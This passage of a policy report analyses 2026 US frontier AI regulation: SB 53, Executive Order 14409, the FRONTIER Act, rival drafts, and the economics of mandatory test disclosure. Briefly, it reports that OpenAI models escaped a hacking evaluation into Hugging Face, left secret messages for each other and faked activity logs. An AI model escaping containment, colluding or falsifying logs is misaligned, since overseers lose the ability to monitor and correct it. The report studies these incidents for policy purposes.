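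A year before this dispute, OpenAI would have been arguing about a voluntary policy, with only its reputation at stake. Under SB 53, the same sentence in that policy could cost it money. But the change is fragile because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already noted, it was legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. If ambiguity turns out to be a good defence, companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

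A bigger test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, as Arnold and Llerena set it out, has several conditions:

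- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- the way it does so demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, a narrower exclusion than KQED described when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's test arguably did not qualify, since it was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment. They considered the third condition the hardest to meet. On the first, they wrote in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

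In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like subverting a developer's monitoring. OES could still reasonably doubt that the incident demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe, but it gave its early answer with less information than later became public, and incident reports are meant to supply such information.

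A report to OES would have added little information in any case. The form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, including how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI detected the breach and how long that took. They want states to have the power to investigate and to write more detailed reporting rules.

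Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No penalty or court ruling under SB 53 appears to be public so far.

### What the state can check

There is little public evidence about what companies have filed with OES. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but not the summaries of internal risks, which SB 53 exempts from public records requests. OES must publish anonymized information about incidents every year from January 2027, but the act doesn't require it to do the same for the summaries, so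 outsiders may never learn how many summaries companies file or what they contain.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, is the most detailed study of the law's implementation. One of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had proposed a national registry of large models in 2023 with Hadfield and O'Reilly. The study describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies say. Although companies had been subject to the law for more than ten months when the study was published, it still lists basic matters as choices for California to make, such as how detailed a framework should be, which companies the policy should cover and how officials should sort incident reports.

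SB 53 itself provides only weak means of verifying what companies report. It gives no agency the power to inspect a company, repeat its tests or demand the assessment behind a summary, though the attorney general can seek evidence in a lawsuit. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found no dedicated regulator and functions spread across several bodies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year fits that prediction fairly well, since a watchdog group made the first accusation and OpenAI itself disclosed its models' role in the hack. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen its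 capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Existing practice or enforceable promises

In one view, these laws mostly make public what the leading companies were already doing. The California legislature comes close to this view in SB 53's findings, which describe published frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. The act accepts the system cards that these developers already published. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low minimum: a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not break it or lie about it.

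Some supporters like the laws for this restraint. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves more room for experimentation than technical requirements or pre-release approval would. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But he also credits the laws with holding developers to their safety commitments, which is more than making them visible.

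The case for seeing the laws as enforceable promises rests on what they add to the voluntary system. A large developer can be fined for breaking its framework or for making a materially false statement about following it. Staff who assess or manage these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the act forbids the company to retaliate. These powers could matter when keeping a promise becomes expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. If a company's framework requires such a pause, ending it early for commercial reasons could now break the law.

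However, a company can change the promises in its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material modification to publish the new framework with a justification. Read literally, this would let a company weaken a safeguard on June 1, release a model under the weaker rule on June 10 and tell the public on July 1. Calvin criticized OpenAI for not updating its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had updated it, the Midas Project's legal complaint would have been much weaker, even with the same model and the same safeguards.

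Companies have weakened their safety frameworks, often without making this clear. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments in the public frameworks of twelve developers, across twelve pairs of successive versions. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of material changes, the company's own account of the revision did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction, and in 30% it did not mention even the general class of commitment. Zhu used an AI model for the first round of coding and individually checked about a third of the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Some of the revisions predate SB 53, and the study does not show that the law caused companies to promise less.

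Requiring a justification is not enough, because a company can explain at length why it revised its framework without listing what it removed. Zhu proposes that companies also have to list every change, which would take little effort. Anthropic already does a form of this for its Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. But it has withdrawn the compliance framework's three earlier versions, so readers cannot check its account of the changes. Having two documents is also a problem, because if only the compliance framework counts as the legal one, any stronger promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

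SB 53 is therefore more than a reporting law, but the strength of its safety duty varies between companies and can fall from one month to the next. The duty is strictest for developers that make specific promises and leave them in place. The Illinois audits could make vague frameworks harder to defend, because an auditor needs something definite to check. But the first audits are at least a year away, and Congress may override them. Bullock (2026) warns in *Congress Should Do Something* that one federal bill would displace state AI laws.

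## US federal policy in 2026: voluntary testing and proposed mandates

The federal government has had no general rule requiring AI developers to report test results since President Trump revoked Biden's order. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let officials test models with advanced hacking abilities before release. Members of Congress have since proposed making tests or audits compulsory and letting the government block dangerous models. None of these proposals had become law by December 5, 2026.

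### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because it considered the cybersecurity threat too great. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a newsletter article, traces Trump's AI executive order to that announcement. Trump planned to sign a first version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), and Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

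Executives won a shorter government review of AI models in the executive order Trump signed on June 2, which allows up to 30 days. The May draft had allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are above it. The other was a voluntary framework that lets a developer:

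- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The definition doesn't use training compute. The model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations from the earlier example was well below the threshold in Biden's order, but the NSA could designate it under Trump's if it were good enough at hacking, while a much larger model with poor hacking skills would fall outside. This avoids the weakness of compute as a measure of danger, but officials can apply the test only once a model exists, and nobody has to notify them before a large training run. Because the threshold is classified, a developer also can't check its model against a published number, as it can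 with 10^26 operations.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on September 1 and to everyone else on October 15, officials could start testing as early as August 2, 74 days before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so the developer could instead give officials only a weekend to test the model.

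Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The provision does not remove any power officials have under other laws.

### Running tests instead of reading results

Trump's order allows officials to test AI models themselves, whereas under Biden's order they read the results of companies' own tests. This changes what officials learn in several ways.

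When a company reports its own test results, it has chosen which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. An official with access to the model can try a different attack, repeat a test that gave an odd result, or work for another week on a promising one. The Future of Life Institute worried that averages in BIS's survey would hide the worst cases, but that concern mostly goes away if officials can see every answer. Using one benchmark for all developers also produces comparable scores, which METR had wanted BIS to collect. The NSA can probably design harder tests than any company can, because it knows about software flaws and foreign operations that it cannot share.

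Officials can learn little from a month of access to a finished model about the developer's next training run, its security for the model's weights, or its staff's internal uses of the model. The order also leaves open whether a developer should supply a version without safeguards. If a model has learned to refuse hacking requests, officials may measure its refusals and underestimate what it could do for someone who got around them. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, one of the four subjects on which Biden's order called for results.

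The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. Officials could then check the companies' claims against their own test results.

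Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing test results.

### The voluntary framework in practice

The framework was due by August 1. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't see which models have crossed the threshold, how the NSA scored them, or whether a developer changed anything as a result. That makes it hard to tell whether the tests work.

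By early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a separate approach from the order, which does not give officials the power to suspend access. Still, a developer deciding whether to accept the government's invitation would have known about the suspension.

The White House widened its requests in the autumn. Its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force then gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing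 the Trump administration's current approach". If that is right, the review is still formally voluntary but largely mandatory in practice.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, after developing it from a broader June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The printed text reads "10✖26", which is 260 operations, but Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure.

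The duties increase with a developer's size. The money thresholds cover the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo yearly audits; report on risks from internal use |
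| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety practices are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover a small model that learned dangerous skills from a larger one unless Congress amended it.

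The federal bill would require a large developer to have a current registration before developing or operating a frontier model. The form covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts but, like New York's statement, leaves out compute and individual training runs. The omission is stranger in the federal bill, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development but doesn't require anyone to tell the Secretary that development has begun. A verifier with access to the developer's records would probably know, but only very large developers would have one.

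**Test results.** The bill borrows much of SB 53 but would give officials more information. A developer would have to publish the results of each catastrophic risk assessment carried out under its framework, while California requires only a summary. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which California does not require companies to share. Summaries of risks from internal use would be due every three months unless the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule.

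The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which no California official can do. If those requirements were demanding, a company could not comply by writing a framework too vague to commit it to anything.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including "loss of control" of a model and any theft of its weights, whether or not anyone suffers harm. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its model escape into Hugging Face to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, though California officials said the incident did not meet their threshold. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, describing a breakout that week as the sort of incident that "shouldn't stay behind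 closed doors".

**Audits and verifiers.** The yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much like the audits in Illinois. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Verifiers could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. They would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the planned response was adequate.

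The test of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test could be lenient. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage and an expected benefit of $20 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model would pass a simple comparison of the two. A verifier could weight disasters more heavily, but the bill doesn't require it.

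**Blocking a model.** The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this may not require the catastrophe itself to be imminent, so the Secretary could act against any model that already posed a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties. A court might well read the phrase more strictly.

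The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. A developer that received the order on June 1 would have until June 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide by July 11, and the order would lapse by July 16 unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. The developer could not go to court until the Secretary issued the final order, except on constitutional claims. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

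The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer do so informally, so companies have something to gain from the bill even though it would give the government formal power to block their models.

### Arguments over the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte presented the bill as a way to focus on the largest developers and give them "clear rules of the road". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that tying the duties to spending would spare start-ups. He is right about the duties involving audits and verifiers, since hardly any start-up has spent $1 billion on AI.

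Policy Gradients, a think-tank publication, makes the best case for the verifiers. It argues that outside specialists have more capacity and expertise than the Commerce Department and compete with each other, while the department would license them and intervene only in an emergency. Licensing partly addresses the risk that companies will hire whichever verifier is easiest to please, because the Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe models.

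The whole scheme relies on that official having staff who can tell good verifiers from bad ones. The July text supports the claim in the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The text lists the position of Under Secretary among its definitions and says that the Secretary appoints the holder, but no section sets up an office or gives it a budget. The only dedicated money is a fee to cover the cost of registration.

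Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August he wanted a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models to the bill.

State law caused a bigger dispute. The July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would have one set of forms instead of four, while the states would give up existing laws in exchange for a federal office that does not yet exist.

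### The Senate draft

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. Thune leads the Republican majority, Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. They had not published the text, so the details come from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters.

The bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan's (2026) summary of the reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Because this is a safety duty, a company could file every report on time and still breach it. The duty would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

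Senators were also considering whether to let the Secretary of Commerce request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Test results would be an obvious form of proof, but so would security plans or staff procedures. Nobody reported a requirement to disclose compute.

The draft would have let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about how broad the blocking power should be and who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

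Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election. Newsquawk's headline *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), citing the news outlet Punchbowl, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic.

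### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had been calling for binding rules since the summer. A week after Trump signed his order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it should go further and require tests for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In a framework published that month, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering companies that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. According to Quartz (2026), the company at the time wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its proposal.

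In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Outside evaluators would have to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

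The draft would also make it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for a block and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would override the main state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

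There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. After the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist it, Anthropic has reason to fear that an official who can stop a model without anyone else's approval could also punish a company for its politics. The FRONTIER Act addresses this danger by requiring written findings, deadlines and court review after the model is stopped, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge's review beforehand. Waiting for a trial could be disastrous if a model is already helping someone build a weapon, but a company wrongly shut down for 45 days in a fast-moving market also loses a great deal.

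No similar defence works for self-certified evaluators. Licensing evaluators would give officials little direct control over developers, so letting anyone call themselves qualified protects nobody from a vindictive government and mostly makes the evidence worse.

Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, which he thinks improve on the FRONTIER Act. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

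### Amodei's outline and the "regulatory capture" charge

On November 30 Amodei published an outline for legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in companies;
- speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement;
- measures to pace the frontier of AI development.

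The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

This goes well beyond the October draft. Embedded evaluators with employee-level access could see failed tests, abandoned experiments and arguments between staff, which a company would be unlikely to put in a written report. The waiting period also regulates a developer's internal use of a model, which the public never sees. Neither measure requires developers to report compute, although officials would need to know when a company was training a model to be able to stop the training.

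Anthropic has begun taking some of the steps in the outline voluntarily. It already works with embedded evaluators, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, at most a quarter of the wait Amodei suggests for a law.

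David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to companies bending regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. In the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) was also sceptical of a chief executive asking the government to impose his own rules on the whole industry. According to the article's summary, the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

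The charge deserves to be taken seriously, because Anthropic is helping to write rules for its own market and already does part of what it wants the law to require. On the same day, Sacks objected to a proposed federal cutoff at 10^25 operations, which suggests the outline keeps the threshold from Anthropic's June framework. But a start-up that crossed that threshold would be covered only if it also met the framework's revenue or spending test.

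Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for a waiting period, which would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. It fits the October draft better, because the company's proposals there would have made audits easier to pass and its own models harder to block, and the loudest objections came from advocates of regulation.

### The proposals compared

The table sorts the main measures by the five-step scale.

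| Measure | Trigger | Compute facts (step 1) | Security, results and mitigations (steps 2–4) | Compulsory tests or audits | Power to block (step 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capability | None | Officials run their own tests | No | None in the order |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties by size | None; registration covers identity and ownership | Published frameworks and results, with unredacted copies to Commerce | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
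| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | None reported | Proof of reasonable precautions, on request | Under negotiation | Yes, if the government judges a model unsafe |
| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier developers | None reported | Security protocols and outside assessments | Yes, by evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Amodei's November outline | Probably more than 10^25 operations, plus a size test | Not among the five elements | Risk assessments | Outside tests, audits and embedded evaluators | Yes, for risky training |

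The third column is nearly empty. Where these proposals mention compute, they use it to decide which companies the law covers, and the companies calculate their own compute. The drafters wanted safety evidence from the start, and the compute notice that was supposed to come first is missing, so "mission creep" is a poor description of federal policy in 2026.

### Status in early December

Executive Order 14409 remains in force. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that Obernolte was still talking to her but had not formally joined it. They did not include the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft among the three serious bills then under consideration. Anthropic's draft is awaiting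 the promised revisions, and Amodei's outline is not yet legislative text.

The other two bills on that list appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before its release, and would rely on independent verifiers to examine it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities or the resources it used to develop them. If CAISI expressed the limit on resources as a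 number of operations, it would cap the compute a company could use for training.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. None would override stronger state laws, a considerable change since July. CCIA, the trade group that wanted BIS to collect less, still argues for a single national rulebook, but technology companies have failed to win one in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

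The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed will have to start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if the new Congress passed the bill in its first month, companies would not face most of the new rules until the summer of 2028.

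## Does a duty to report test results become a duty to be safe?

A duty to report test results does not legally require a company to make its model safe. It sets no passing score and does not block a model's release, so a company can report an alarming result and put the model on sale the next day. Under Executive Order 14110, a company could have told the Commerce Department that its model had helped testers plan a biological weapon, and the order would have given officials no power to intervene.

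*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, makes a similar distinction. Licensing and minimum standards can keep a seller out of a market directly, while disclosure can do so only if customers avoid the seller's poor products and it goes out of business. A confidential report to a government doesn't have that effect, because customers never see it. California's public summaries could have it, though probably few people choose a chatbot based on its risk assessment.

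A duty to report test results does not legally require companies to make their systems safe. Companies may still behave differently once they have to report, but the evidence that they do is uneven.

### How reporting can change what companies do

Under BIS's proposed rule, a company that had run no tests would have had to tell the agency, which might have asked why. That could have encouraged companies to test. But no company is known to have started testing because of the 2024 survey, and the largest developers had already promised to test their models.

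Companies can also learn from a questionnaire which tests officials consider normal. If BIS had asked every quarter for scores on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that METR suggested, developers would have had a good reason to run it. BIS never asked for those scores, and NIST never finished the guidance that would have had a similar effect.

The EU's code of practice shows this effect more clearly. The code is voluntary, but the duties already in Article 55 have made it a yardstick even for companies that refuse to sign it.

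A disclosure requirement is sometimes followed by a performance standard. Congress required disclosure of cars' rollover risks in 2000 and provided for minimum performance standards on rollovers in 2005. Dranove and Jin say the disclosure fostered the standards, but imposing them still took a second act of Congress.

Test results can also matter in court. If a model injures someone, a written result from before its release may show that the company knew of the hazard. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point to lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which companies' failure to disclose risks was at issue. Most of this legal exposure comes from testing rather than reporting, because the company has the result on file whether or not officials have a copy. Reporting adds a dated record and makes it harder for managers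 to say they never saw the result. For AI models, this legal exposure is still only a possibility.

Experience in the medical device industry suggests that fear of lawsuits can also make companies report less. Dickinson (1996), a journalist who covered the industry, wrote that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found deficiencies in complaint files and incident reporting at about 80% of the companies they inspected. He thought the reason was obvious. A prompt report could invite a lawsuit, so companies thought carefully before sending one. Before the reporting rule existed, the FDA often learned of product recalls more than a year after they happened.

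Penalties for false statements, like those in California's law, have a more limited effect. They give a company a reason to report accurately, but an accurate report can describe poor security. For example, an executive who has to state that only 20 employees can access the model weights will want someone to check first, and that person may find that the number is 200. The company can then either restrict access or report the higher number. No such penalty is known to have been imposed so far.

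There is better evidence that officials can press companies informally. The suspension of Anthropic's model in 2026 and the White House's deadline for hiring auditors both went beyond the voluntary review in the June order. Neither step followed from a federal duty to report test results, because no such duty existed. These steps show how officials may act once they are worried about a model, and a report of bad results could worry them sooner.

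### Why a company might test less

Mulani and Whittlestone worried that a duty to report bad results would discourage companies from looking for them. Economists had studied the same problem decades earlier. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will choose to forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they called a paradox.

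Their model assumes testing costs nothing, and the paradox depends on what buyers infer from silence. If disclosure is optional and a seller says nothing, buyers assume it has tested the product and is hiding a bad result. A seller whose result is a little better than buyers expect gains by publishing it. Buyers then expect even worse results from the sellers who are still silent, so the best of those gains by publishing too. This continues until almost every seller has disclosed.

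If the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they know, buyers conclude that a silent seller has not tested, because a seller with a result would have had to publish it. A seller who fears a bad result can therefore choose not to test and plausibly claim not to know.

Polinsky and Shavell drop the assumption that testing is free. In their model, each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how much harm that product does. The cost of testing varies between firms. Consumers can't see whether a firm has tested, but the state can find out at least sometimes, so it can enforce a disclosure duty. In the basic version, firms are not liable for harm.

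An invented product shows how this works. It does harm worth either 2 or 6 to each buyer, with equal odds, and buyers subtract the harm they expect from what they are willing to pay. It costs nothing to make, and demand is a straight line that starts at a price of 10 and falls by 1 for each extra unit sold. The firm's best possible profit is then:

(10 − expected harm)² ÷ 4

| Rule | Average profit if the firm tests | Profit if it does not test | Value of the test to the firm |
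|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure required | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Disclosure optional | 11.125 | 6.25 | 4.875 |

If disclosure is required, a firm that tests earns 16 when the harm is 2 and 4 when the harm is 6, for an average of 10. A firm that does not test earns 9, because buyers expect the average harm of 4.

Suppose disclosure is optional and four firms in every six can test for less than 4.875. Those four test, and two of them find low harm and publish the result. The other two find high harm and publish nothing, like the two that never tested. The average harm among the four firms that publish nothing is (6 + 6 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 5, so each earns 6.25. A firm that tests can earn 16 from a good result and still earn 6.25 from a bad one.

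A test that costs 3 is worth running only if disclosure is optional. A firm that can hide a bad result risks less by testing, and buyers' suspicion of firms that disclose nothing makes it more expensive not to test.

Polinsky and Shavell show that society can be better off under either rule, so the rule that produces more testing is not necessarily better. If disclosure is optional, buyers of the most harmful products get no warning. If disclosure is required and demand is linear, a test is worth only half as much to the firm as to society, so too few firms test. In an earlier article, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Some of the tests that a reporting duty discourages may therefore have been a waste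 of money.

Liability would also change the result in Polinsky and Shavell's model. If firms had to compensate every buyer for any harm, buyers would not care how dangerous the product was, and the two disclosure rules would have the same effect.

These economic models only partly fit AI reports. In them, a company loses sales when buyers read a bad result, but the reports under Executive Order 14110 were confidential. The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model also cannot repair a product after testing it, while an AI developer can retrain a model or add safeguards. Both differences make testing more attractive to AI developers. But an official who reads about a hazard may try to delay the AI model's release, which could cost the developer more than lost sales would.

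### A test that stops being worth running

Suppose a test costs a company 1 and has a 10% chance of finding a hazard. Repairing the hazard early is worth 30 to the company, because a repair after release would cost more and might come after an accident. On average, testing gains the company 2:

10% × 30 − 1 = 2

Now suppose the company must report the hazard, and officials respond by pressing for a delay that costs it 40. Testing loses 2 on average:

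10% × (30 − 40) − 1 = −2

A company that cares only about money will not run the test, so the hazard stays in the model and officials don't learn about it. The government would have learned more if it had asked for the results and promised not to act on them.

The company would test only if the delay cost it less than 20. Officials might keep the cost below that by, for example, setting a short deadline for their review. Letting the company report the hazard and its repair together would also help. Clause (C) of the American order covered mitigations as well as results, so a company could have shown that it had already fixed a problem.

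A testing duty requires the company to find out whether there is a hazard, even though it expects to lose 2 by running the test. It will comply if the expected penalty for skipping the test is greater than 2. One time in ten, it finds the hazard and can repair it before release.

But the company still wants to find nothing. Suppose it could run a weak test that costs 0.1 and has a 1% chance of finding the hazard. Its expected loss would be only 0.2, a tenth of the loss from the proper test:

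1% × (30 − 40) − 0.1 = −0.2

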